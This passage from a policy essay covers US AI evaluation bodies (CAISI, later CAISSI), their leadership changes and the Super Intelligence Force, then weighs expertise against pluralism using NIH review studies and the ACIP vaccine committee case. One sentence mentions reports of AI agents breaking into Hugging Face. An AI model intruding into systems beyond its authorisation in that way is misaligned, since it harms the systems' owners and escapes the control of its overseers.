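In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He added, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He wanted CAISI both to evaluate AI systems and to "enhance" American innovation. These tasks can conflict, because an agency that is supposed to help an industry may hesitate to publish an embarrassing test result.

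The second renaming followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed (STL.News, *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new term covers all AI, so the new name does not mean that CAISSI studies only machines more capable than people.

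### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but dropped him within days. According to Mitchell, the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

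MeriTalk summarises another explanation from the Washington Post, that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, since Commerce did not say why it had changed direction. If the Post is right, either nobody had checked Burns's career or the people who chose him did not think it disqualified him.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Mitchell also cites a report that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's newest model, so the government had not stopped dealing with the company.

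Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July, three months after taking over. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but gave no reason, although an official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but CAISSI still had none in November.

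Fall's departure is hard to explain as the removal of a distrusted community, because the administration itself had chosen him and he had served Trump before. Instability at CAISI therefore had causes besides the politics of its staff.

### CAISSI and the White House

On 12 October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute six months earlier, around the time Burns was removed.

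On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two anonymous former officials who said the White House arrangement was informal. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

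Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might politicise decisions about hacking and biological weapons, or soften findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such posts. Others thought working closer to the president could bring CAISSI more attention and money.

The Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a finding. But when an institute publishes nothing, outsiders cannot compare its conclusions with its data or notice which results are missing. The halt in publication therefore matters more than the reporting line, because an office can publish its methods and results or keep them secret whether or not it answers directly to the president.

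### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the posts and careers of the force's four leaders.

| Leader | Government post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of national intelligence | Chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission; US attorney in New York |
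| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Solicitor general of Virginia; chief counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary for research and engineering at the Pentagon | Chief business officer of Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz |

All four have law degrees, and Clayton also has an engineering degree. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Hegseth is a member too, and the charter lists two outside participants, the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

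Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The institute's founders had not made religious groups prominent. Independent scientists are not on the list, although some may belong to the public interest groups. The listed groups have no vote, so the force can hear all of them and still follow its leaders' views.

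Those leaders come from different parts of government, but Trump told them to make sure that the United States continues to lead the world in AI, a mandate that assumes an answer to one of the main questions about the technology. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with other risks. He may be right, but anyone who thought that the race itself was the main danger would have to argue against the force's purpose. The Manhattan Project's mandate narrowed opinion in the same way.

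The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027, 120 days later, to report. It commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The study should bring in scientific advice, but that advice may not be wholly independent of the task force, because Sacks, one of its outside participants, had joined the council earlier in the year (Axios, *Inside the White House's AI power center*).

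The force's leaders also warned companies not to delay telling the government about incidents. But the White House said the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Democrats in Congress complained that a task force could not replace enforceable safeguards. The force is reportedly chartered to consider whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, and to examine the dangers of excessive regulation.

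### What an elected government may decide

The administration's best argument is that voters choose presidents partly to set priorities. A government may decide that hacking matters more than bias, or that its testing agency should help American companies compete. The Biden administration used the same authority when it set up the institute, told it what to study and appointed Paul Christiano despite reported objections from staff. If later officials had no right to change these decisions, the first community to staff the institute could have kept its influence permanently, which is one sign of capture.

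This argument applies to the choice of what CAISSI studies, but not to the handling of its findings. A minister who prefers tests for biological weapons to tests for discrimination has made a political choice. If the minister then hides a result showing that a model can help to make a biological weapon, the public can no longer judge whether that choice was wise. Critics of the White House arrangement worry about this control over findings, and they can't tell from outside whether it has happened.

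Critics also say that the government has lost expertise. NIST dismissed dozens of employees in early 2025, and the Associated Press reported further departures from CAISSI. In June 2026 Axios reported that advisers were leaving the White House too, including Cairncross's head of policy. But no published figures show how many of those who left CAISSI could test advanced models, or how many left because of their beliefs. Some may have gone for better pay, since AI companies compete for the same people.

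### A former employer or a worldview?

Burns's removal could have been reasonable even if he was the most capable candidate. CAISI tested Anthropic's models, and a director who had worked at Anthropic might own shares in the company, hope to return to it or want to protect former colleagues. Federal ethics rules usually require officials to stand aside for about a year from matters involving a former employer. A CAISI director who stood aside from everything involving Anthropic would miss much of the job, so choosing someone else might be simpler.

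People with a financial conflict can sell shares and wait out a period of recusal, but people rejected for their worldview would have to change their beliefs or pretend to. Rejecting someone for beliefs or associations instead of competence is political screening. A former employer can also be a rough proxy for a worldview. Anthropic, for example, had early investors and a director with links to effective altruism. But officials are not reported to have objected to Burns's beliefs, and his job at Anthropic does not show what they were.

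Officials' treatment of similar cases helps show whether a conflict of interest was the real reason. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, whose models CAISI tested too, but the Post's explanation concerned only Anthropic. That could be because he had worked at Anthropic more recently, or because it was the company in dispute with the government. Elon Musk was running xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, when he led the cost-cutting effort that targeted NIST in 2025. Kupor came from a firm that invests in AI companies, although he was to help coordinate policy rather than run tests. The seriousness of any conflict would depend on what he still owned.

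The comparisons raise doubts about whether the administration applied one standard to everyone, but they don't establish why it removed Burns. The Commerce Department could have settled much of the argument by naming the conflict of interest and saying whether recusal would have resolved it. Its public explanation did neither, and it leaves open the possibility that Burns lost the post because of the government's quarrel with his former employer, in which case neither his beliefs nor his finances mattered much.

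### What political alignment does to performance

Governments have a practical reason to prefer staff who share their aims. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) measured how much worse officials perform when they do not. They linked personnel records of the US federal bureaucracy from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration records, and counted officials as aligned if they belonged to the president's party. Political appointees turned over with each change of party, but career civil servants did not, so many of them worked under presidents they had probably voted against.

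To find out how this affected their work, Spenkuch and colleagues examined officers who managed government contracts, comparing each officer's contracts under different presidents. When the White House passes from one party to the other, a Democratic officer goes from aligned to misaligned, or the reverse. Simply comparing Democrats with Republicans would be misleading, because they might have different skills or handle different purchases. Following the same officer across presidents removes the effect of any fixed difference between officers.

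Cost overruns on contracts under misaligned officers were 8 per cent higher than the average overrun, so if a typical contract cost 10 per cent more than planned, a misaligned officer's would cost about 10.8 per cent more. Spenkuch and colleagues found signs that morale was the cause, with officers less motivated to pursue the aims of a government they disagreed with.

The administration can cite this result as evidence that people do worse work when they disagree with their leaders, even when the work is routine and their competence has not changed. If an official who dislikes the president manages contracts less well, a researcher who thinks the president's AI policy is reckless might also put in less effort. Choosing someone sympathetic could then improve CAISSI's work even if that person were no more skilled.

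But the study did not test what happens when a government dismisses misaligned officers. Replacements who know less about contracts could easily add more to contract costs than the original officers' lower morale did, and dismissals might discourage the colleagues who remain. The benefit would also last only until the other party won, when the new president would have the same reason to replace staff chosen to agree with the last one. Keeping career staff through changes of government lowers morale somewhat each time, but it preserves their experience.

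The result is also a poor guide to a body whose job includes delivering bad news. A cost overrun measures how well an officer carries out a task that everyone agrees on. CAISSI's most useful finding might be that a popular American model is dangerous, and a researcher eager to support the president's aims could be slower to report it. The study does not show how alignment affects that kind of honesty. Party registration is also a rough measure of worldview, since Democrats and Republicans can both be longtermists.

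### Whether balance returned

Nineteen months after the administration dropped the words "AI safety", its Super Intelligence Force took up many of the same questions. At its first meeting, the force asked the science advisers to study hacking and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". The first two subjects had been central to the original institute's tests, and loss of control was a main concern of the effective altruists whom critics distrusted.

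This weakens the claim that the institute studied these dangers only because effective altruists had influenced it. Security officials had their own reasons to study them, and by October 2026 reports of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face had given others a reason too. The comparison is imperfect, because those incidents might have led any government to study these dangers, and ideas that the community introduced could have remained influential after the people who held them were gone. Discrimination, which critics had said the institute neglected, is not among the three areas, although the force's report is also supposed to cover civil liberties.

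Removing people can also make a small institute nominally more balanced but less able to do its work. Suppose that six of ten testers share a worldview. Dismissing three of them reduces the group's share from 60 to 43 per cent and leaves seven testers. Hiring four people with other views instead results in the same share, with fourteen testers. Hiring costs more, and CAISSI would have to pay for it out of $10 million a year. It would also need a director who stayed long enough to do the hiring.

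## What is lost when a programme trades expertise for pluralism, or the reverse?

In a young field, most of the people who know the subject may have learned it from one another. A government that hires them for their knowledge also gets their shared assumptions, and it loses both if it turns them away. Nobody has measured this tradeoff inside a weapons project or an AI safety institute. The best measurements come from medical research, where panels of specialists judge thousands of grant applications a year and researchers can later check how some of the science turned out.

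### Favouritism and knowledge in the same reviewer

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks committees of working scientists to score grant applications, and funds them almost strictly in order of score. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) asked whether reviewers favour work close to their own and whether they also judge it more accurately. Her earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH rules kept co-authors and colleagues out of the discussion, so her measure mostly reflects closeness of subject.

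Li needed to know the quality of rejected applications as well as successful ones. The grants she studied required so much preliminary work that applicants often published it even if they were turned down. She therefore counted later citations to papers that applicants published on the same topic as the application within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have funded them.

Good scientists get more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so a simple comparison could mistake merit for favouritism. To avoid this, Li used a feature of the committees. Permanent members serve for four years and do most of the initial assessments, while temporary members come in as needed and have less influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting whom equal numbers of reviewers had cited, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent. In simplified form, she estimated

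chance of funding = a + bR + cQ + dRQ,

where Q is the application's quality and R is the number of permanent members related to the applicant. If b is positive, a related reviewer helps an application regardless of its quality, which is bias. If d is positive, quality makes more difference when a related reviewer is present, which is expertise. A biased reviewer with no special knowledge would raise every related applicant's chances equally. An impartial expert would help the strong applications and hurt the weak ones.

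Li found that permanent members were biased towards applicants related to them, but also better at judging those applicants' quality. Bias from one more related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 per cent. That is about as much as the applicant would have gained from a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality. An extra 100 citations raised the chance by 1.09 points for applicants related to a permanent member, compared with 0.67 points for similar applicants related only to a temporary one.

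To compare the two effects, Li simulated what the committees would have funded if they had treated related applicants as unrelated, which removes both the bias and the expertise. The funding outcome changed for about 2,500 applications, and the funded research produced 2 to 3 per cent fewer citations and publications. The benefits of expertise therefore outweighed the harm from bias, but only narrowly, and in the published article Li writes only that they "weakly dominate" it. The committees also differed greatly. In the worst quarter to a third of them, better applications were less likely to get funded. The NIH might gain more by finding out why those committees do badly than by excluding related reviewers from all committees.

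Li's result is limited as evidence about worldviews because the citations come from the same scientific community as the reviewers. If a whole field overrates an approach, papers that use it will collect citations, and reviewers who favour it will look well informed. Her method can therefore detect reviewers who favour their own specialty more than the wider field does, but not a bias that the whole field shares.

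Her simulation also leaves out people who never applied. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li told Love that researchers who expect a biased panel may put less effort into their research and applications. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she said that students from minorities or rural institutions might avoid a field that looked like a club. The 2 to 3 per cent is therefore the benefit of keeping related reviewers for one round of decisions, and the long-run benefit could be smaller.

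### Close reviewers can be harsher

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* that specialists gave lower scores to work close to their own. They ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease in question, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

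Boudreau and colleagues measured the intellectual distance between reviewers and proposals by comparing the standard subject keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's own publications. On a scale of 1 to 10, the most distant reviewers gave scores about one point higher than the closest ones. Reviewers were assigned at random, so distance itself must have caused the difference, probably because specialists notice flaws that others miss. Ranking proposals by the closest reviewers' scores alone would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150.

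Two differences between the studies may explain their opposite results. NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications in a meeting, while the medical school's reviewers worked alone and saw no names. If knowing the names caused the results to differ, a programme could reduce favouritism by hiding them and still keep its specialists. But this would work badly in a field of a few dozen people, who would recognise one another's ideas.

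The medical school's reviewers also marked down unusual ideas. Boudreau and colleagues measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored markedly lower. Specialists and more distant reviewers seem to have penalised novelty about equally, so adding reviewers from neighbouring fields would not have protected the most original proposals.

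A mixed panel may reject the unusual work that its variety was meant to encourage if its members see one another's scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports an experiment in which 369 reviewers were shown the scores that other reviewers had given. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. A mixed panel is more likely to include someone who dislikes a given proposal, and that person's low score may lead the others to lower theirs.

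Boudreau and colleagues could not tell which proposals deserved to succeed, and the most novel ones may have been worse on average. Their reviewers were all medical researchers at one university. The experiment shows how differences in knowledge affect judgement, but it did not test differences in values or include ordinary citizens.

### When a leading scientist dies

Experts can also affect a field by discouraging others from entering it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) examines what happened to areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early. Such deaths are useful evidence because they are usually unrelated to how well the field was doing.

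After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the area, while people who had never worked with the star published more. Azoulay and colleagues found an average increase of 8.6 per cent among non-collaborators in their working paper, which covers 452 deaths. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the leadership of the field while the star was alive.

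Azoulay and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a dominant group can keep out good work without breaking any rule. They report that outsiders entered only those areas that were less hostile to ideas from elsewhere. This helps to explain why a field may stay closed after its leader is removed, if the leader's former collaborators still control the journals and grants.

Waldinger found that departments that lost star scientists in the German dismissals suffered lasting damage. His results seem to conflict with those of Azoulay and colleagues because he measured what happened to departments, while they measured who contributed to a field. A star's death can badly damage a university while giving researchers elsewhere an opening. A government with only one programme faces the same risk as the university unless it can recruit the newcomers.

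### What Wikipedia can and cannot show

None of these researchers measured political or philosophical beliefs. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) came closer in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, a study of Wikipedia editors. According to UChicago News' *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, they estimated the politics of more than 600,000 editors from how often each had worked on liberal or conservative articles. For each of over 200,000 articles, they then measured the editors' polarisation by the variance of their political scores. A group of moderates and a group split between left and right can have the same average score, but the split group has a much higher variance.

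More polarised groups of Wikipedia editors tended to produce better articles on politics, social issues and science, by Wikipedia's own six-step quality scale. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for viewpoint diversity in universities, summarises the debates in these groups as more competitive, but also longer and more constructive.

Shi and colleagues did not assign editors to articles, so the relationship may run partly the other way, with good articles attracting a wider range of editors. Editors also choose to take part, and anyone who finds the arguments unbearable can leave. In Nautilus' *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, one of the researchers described a good article as readable, comprehensive and well sourced. Having editors from both sides is likely to make an article more comprehensive, but that does not show that a similarly mixed team would be better at designing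 a reactor.

Wikipedia's working conditions are also unlike those of a secret or urgent programme. Its editors summarise sources that anyone can check, have no deadline, and can undo a mistake in seconds. The Interim Committee of 1945 had a deadline and secret information, and nobody could undo its decision once the bomb had fallen. The Wikipedia result is encouraging for writing evidence summaries for ministers, which is the work in a government programme that most resembles editing an encyclopedia.

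### When another insider does harm

An invented example shows how the same experts can improve a panel and then make it worse. A panel of four scores proposals out of 100, and everyone's score counts equally. Outsiders make random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. Insiders know the subject better, so their random errors have a standard deviation of only 8 points, but they all overrate work in their own tradition by b points. The random errors are independent of one another. If k of the four members are insiders, the panel's mean squared error on a proposal from that tradition is

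((4 − k)·20² + k·8²)/16 + (kb/4)² = 100 − 21k + k²b²/16.

Each insider who replaces an outsider reduces the random part of the total by 21. All the insiders share the same bias, so it does not average out, and the amount it adds to the total grows with the square of their number. The table shows the results for a bias of 10 points. The typical error is the square root of the total.

| Insiders on the panel | Random part | Bias part | Typical error in points |
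|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 79 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 58 | 25 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 37 | 56 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 100 | 10.8 |

The panel is most accurate with two insiders. A third makes it less accurate, and four insiders do worse than four outsiders who know much less. In general, a panel with k insiders is more accurate than one made up entirely of outsiders only if the bias, b, satisfies b² < 336/k. The bias must therefore be below about 18.3 points for one insider to help, and below about 9.2 for four.

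If the chair knew the size of the bias and subtracted it, the four insiders would have a typical error of only 4 points, by far the best result available. But a programme on a new technology seldom has the past results needed to estimate the bias. Outsiders may also be biased. Mixing the two groups cancels some of the error if outsiders underrate the insiders' tradition, but not if they share the insiders' enthusiasm.

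Li's theoretical model has a similar turning point. A committee follows a biased expert's advice while the bias is small, because the information is worth having. Once the bias passes a certain level, the committee ignores the advice and the expert's knowledge goes unused. Experts who want to influence a programme therefore have their own reason to welcome checks on their bias.

### What pluralism costs

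Pluralism in selection, which means choosing people partly to represent several worldviews, can lead to false balance. If 98 out of 100 specialists accept a finding and a panel seats one supporter and one opponent, a minister who watches them argue may conclude that the experts are evenly divided.

*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a few eminent American physicists deliberately cast doubt on the evidence about tobacco smoke, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Several had made their names in Cold War weapons research, and Oreskes and Conway attribute their campaign largely to a fear that regulation threatened free enterprise. Adding these physicists to a panel of climate scientists would have made it more ideologically diverse without making their claims about the climate any better supported.

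The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried in 2015 to say when dissent harms research. They proposed four conditions that are together sufficient:

- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research breaks the established standards of the field;
- it avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public;
- the two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

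Dissent that meets Biddle and Leuschner's conditions can waste scientists' time on worthless objections and make them afraid to defend their findings. An unpopular opinion alone does not meet the conditions, so they are safer than a rule against fringe views. But as with Longino's conditions for criticism, the dominant community in a captured programme would be judging its own critics. Biddle and Leuschner's conditions also cover only dissent that favours producers, so they would not apply to a badly supported warning about a new technology, which could also do harm.

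Pluralism also takes time. An NIH application gets up to three initial reviewers, while the medical school's proposals had an average of about 14 each. That is nearly five times as much reading, not counting the time needed to settle disagreements. Delay matters most when a rival may finish first or a disease is spreading. Yet some participants may want delay. The Franck Report recommended postponing even a demonstration of the bomb if an arms race was inevitable, so the scientists were proposing a delay that the army would have seen as a drawback. In a secret programme, every extra adviser is also another person who might pass on secrets, as Fuchs and Hall did at Los Alamos.

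People who disagree about a programme's aims may also work less well together. Spenkuch and colleagues found that US contract officers did worse under presidents of the other party, even though the work was routine. An engineering team that debates every week whether to build the device will build it slowly. That is a reason to hold the debate in the body that oversees the team, which can also act on a decision to stop.

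Finally, a programme can't balance worldviews without finding out what people believe. Shi and colleagues could infer editors' politics from public edits, but a government that did the same to job applicants would be investigating their opinions. Asking directly is more honest, but applicants can lie, and those with unpopular beliefs have the most reason to. If a government keeps a list of dissenters so that it can include more of them, a later government could also use that list to remove them.

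Officials can ask about applicants' views less intrusively by keeping to the programme's research questions. An AI testing body could ask applicants which dangers they would test for first and what evidence would change their minds, without asking about their religion, how they vote or their views on future generations. The answers would also reveal more about the assumptions that would affect the work. Applicants could still guess which answers the panel wanted.

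### Dividing the work

The balance between expertise and pluralism should depend on the task. Specialists should have more influence where a competent opponent could check the result and would have to accept it, and a wider group should have more where people who agree on all the facts could still reasonably disagree.

| Task | Who should have more influence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a device or AI model can do | Specialists | Other specialists can repeat the measurement |
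| Engineering | Specialists | A test can show whether the design works |
| Summarising the evidence for ministers | Specialists with different worldviews | They know the subject and can notice one another's omissions |
| Choosing which problems to study | A plural body | Nobody may collect the evidence that would show a neglected problem was important |
| Deciding how much risk to accept | A plural body | The public bears the risk, and people disagree about which errors are worse |
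| Deciding whether and how to use the result | A plural body | Technical skill gives no special authority over the purposes it serves |

Li's results support giving specialists the main say in judging the quality of work within a field. The evidence for giving a plural body the other tasks is weaker. Azoulay and colleagues showed that outsiders can take a field in valuable new directions, but those outsiders were still scientists. The case for including people who are not experts at all rests mainly on their right to a say in risks they will bear, which citation counts cannot confirm or refute.

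The obvious objection is that deciding which problems matter overlaps with judging scientific merit. NIH reviewers judge a problem's importance and the method's feasibility, then combine these and other considerations in a single score. Li quotes a guide for applicants in which a reviewer imagines believing that his own specialty, neurotoxicology, is the real area of interest, and concluding that people who don't work on it are "not doing interesting science". Such a reviewer would be deciding which problems matter while supposedly judging scientific merit. Even a measurement can involve values, as when pathologists in the dioxin studies had to decide which doubtful tumours to count.

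A plural body can only choose among options that it knows about, and specialists usually tell it what is possible. In 1945 the Scientific Panel reported that it could see no acceptable alternative to military use of the atomic bomb. That conclusion combined a technical judgement about whether a demonstration would work with a judgement about what was acceptable. A committee with no physicists of its own would have struggled to separate the two.

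These objections rule out a clean separation, but the division can still be useful. The NIH's initial reviewers already score importance and feasibility separately, before the committee gives a single overall score. If funding decisions used the separate scores, a different group could reconsider a problem's importance without having to reassess the method. Pathologists can report their results with and without the doubtful tumours, which shows whether the value judgement affects the conclusion and, if it does, what the people responsible for the decision have to decide. There will be too many such choices to report them all, so specialists will still have to judge which ones matter.

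The division is hardest to keep in a small, secret and hurried programme, where the same few people may do everything. Even there, the decision about using the technology usually comes last, so a wider group can prepare for it while the engineers work. The Manhattan Project had been running for nearly three years before Stimson set up the Interim Committee, which had about a month to reach its first recommendation.

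## Which rules and structures can keep a programme open to several worldviews?

A wider group can decide what a programme is for while specialists do the technical work, but officials who are free to appoint anyone to that group can fill it with people who agree with them. Governments have tried to prevent this with a legal duty of balance, open nominations, lay members, rival institutions, organised opposition and limited terms. A dispute over American vaccine policy has recently tested the duty of balance in court.

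### A legal duty of balance

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) requires agencies to keep each advisory committee "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in relation to the work it does. Judges have had to decide what "fairly balanced" means. In *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Murphy (2026) relied on two lines of earlier decisions when he ruled on the country's vaccine advisers.

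The National Anti-Hunger Coalition brought a 1983 case over a presidential cost-cutting committee. A federal appeals court explained in that case that Congress wanted people directly affected by a committee's work to have some representation on it. Later courts have used this explanation to decide who may sue.

In Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler (2020), a case about advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency, another appeals court accepted that an agency can balance a committee in many different ways, but held that judges may still ask whether the balance is fair given the committee's task. It also held that agencies must guard against improper influence from special interests or from the official who appoints the members.

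FACA applies only to committees, panels, task forces and similar groups that the government sets up or uses to obtain advice or recommendations (U.S. Code, 2024). An agency's staff are not such a group, and neither are the scientists who receive its grants. Nobody could have used the clause to challenge Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, or to defend Collin Burns in 2026, because both men were to work for an agency rather than sit on a committee advising it.

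The definition in U.S. Code (2023) also excludes committees made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal officials, and committees created by the National Academy of Sciences or the National Academy of Public Administration. A government can therefore avoid the duty by taking advice only from people it already employs. The exemption for officials does not cover a committee with even one other member, so the Super Intelligence Force might not qualify if its two outside participants count as members and hold no federal post.

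FACA does not cover a programme's mandate, hiring or grants, although a single worldview often enters through them before any committee meets.

### The vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccine use since 1964. Its votes have more force than most advice because federal laws refer to them. Most private insurers, for example, must pay in full for the vaccines the committee recommends.

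On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine sceptic, dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He named the first replacements two days later and added others in September and January. The new committee voted to stop routinely recommending COVID-19 vaccination and to have patients discuss it with their doctors instead. It also voted 8 to 3 to let parents decide whether to vaccinate newborns against hepatitis B if the mother had tested negative. In January 2026 the CDC cut its routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without involving even the new committee.

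The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, and other medical groups had sued Kennedy. Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, made a preliminary ruling on 16 March 2026, deciding only that the groups were likely to win.

By then the committee had 15 members. Murphy found that at most six had meaningful experience with vaccines. He assumed that two of those six were qualified, without assessing them, because they had joined after the doctors asked for the order. Of the 13 members he did assess, he could find no vaccine expertise in the record for six, including a psychiatrist, a transplant surgeon and an emergency doctor. Three others had some relevant experience, but too little to count as expertise. One was a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both recent. Another, Robert Malone, had worked on mRNA technology more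 than thirty years earlier.

Murphy compared these careers with the committee's charter, which called for expertise in vaccines or immunisation, and with its membership balance plan, which set out how the health department would achieve a fair balance. Federal regulations required such a plan when Kennedy began replacing the members, but the government dropped that requirement in December 2025.

The way Kennedy chose the members also counted against him. Appointments had traditionally taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, conflict-of-interest forms and a steering committee review. Kennedy named the first replacements less than four months after taking office, and his department had not advertised the posts in the government's official journal.

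### Expertise or worldview?

The doctors had complained that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines and that he had influenced the committee improperly. Murphy instead based his decision on the members' lack of expertise, reasoning that a committee of non-experts could not represent a fair balance of opinion among experts. A judge can check members' careers against a committee's charter much more easily than he can measure their worldviews. But this method would not detect a committee of well-qualified people who all made the same assumptions.

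Murphy also had little evidence from the government, which relied on the short biographies on the committee's website. He acknowledged that fuller evidence might show more relevant experience. Siri, who was a lawyer for Kennedy's presidential campaign, agrees with the judge about what was missing. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, he complains that the government could have filed the members' CVs and never did.

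Kennedy's supporters say it was the old committee that was one-sided. *RFK Jr. Overhauls ACIP Rules to Focus More on Vaccine Injuries* quotes Rick Jaffe, a lawyer for Children's Health Defense, the campaign group that publishes The Defender, where the article appeared. Jaffe calls the old committee "a captured committee for a narrow band of scientists" who, he says, wanted ever more vaccines. Kennedy had cited the old members' financial ties to drug companies.

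If most vaccine specialists think the benefits of routine childhood vaccines far exceed the risks, a committee that mostly agrees with them is not lopsided. Jaffe's argument would be stronger if he confined it to inductive risk, because people who have spent their careers preventing infections may all demand the same amount of evidence of a rare harm before changing a recommendation. That would be a reason to add a few members who knew the evidence and weighed the risks differently, but not to replace everyone. The new members did not all think alike either, since three opposed the change on hepatitis B.

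### What the judge could do about it

Murphy suspended the appointments of the 13 members he had assessed, every vote the new committee had taken, and the cut to the childhood schedule. The government had asked him to suspend only as many members as needed to correct any imbalance he found. He refused because that would have meant choosing the committee himself, by veto. He also declined to bar the committee from meeting, and he did not reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed. Kennedy remained free to appoint a different committee.

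Another weakness of advisory committees is that officials can ignore them. In the childhood schedule case, the government argued that the CDC could change the schedule without consulting the committee. Murphy disagreed, mainly because several laws link insurance and other health benefits to the committee's recommendations. A committee that no other law mentions would lack this protection. President Truman, for example, was free to reject his scientific advisers' opposition to the hydrogen bomb in 1949.

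### Rewriting the charter

In April 2026 Kennedy approved a new charter for the committee. According to HealthDay's *New Rules May Allow Broader Picks for CDC Vaccine Panel* (2026), the charter allows members who know about "recovery from serious vaccine injuries". The Defender reports that it also admits experts in toxicology and children's neurological development, and people "knowledgeable in the field of medicine".

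*RFK Jr.'s HHS rewrites rules governing key CDC vaccine committee* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the charter now also requires members to look for gaps in research on vaccine safety, consider the cumulative effects of childhood vaccines and review other countries' schedules. Three medical groups that are sceptical of vaccines gained non-voting places. Demetre Daskalakis, who had resigned from the CDC over its vaccine policy, told Goodman that the new charter would direct the committee's attention to risks alone. In a statement to the Associated Press, a health department spokesman called the renewal routine (*Updated rules for CDC vaccine advisory panel reflect Kennedy skepticism*, 2026). The department must renew the charter every two years, but that does not explain why it changed the criteria.

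The new criteria matter because judges assess a committee's balance against its task, and Murphy used the charter to identify that task and the expertise it required. An official who rewrites the charter can therefore change the standard that the next committee must meet. HealthDay reports that Dorit Reiss, a specialist in vaccine policy, thinks the wording suggests the department has some of the suspended members in mind.

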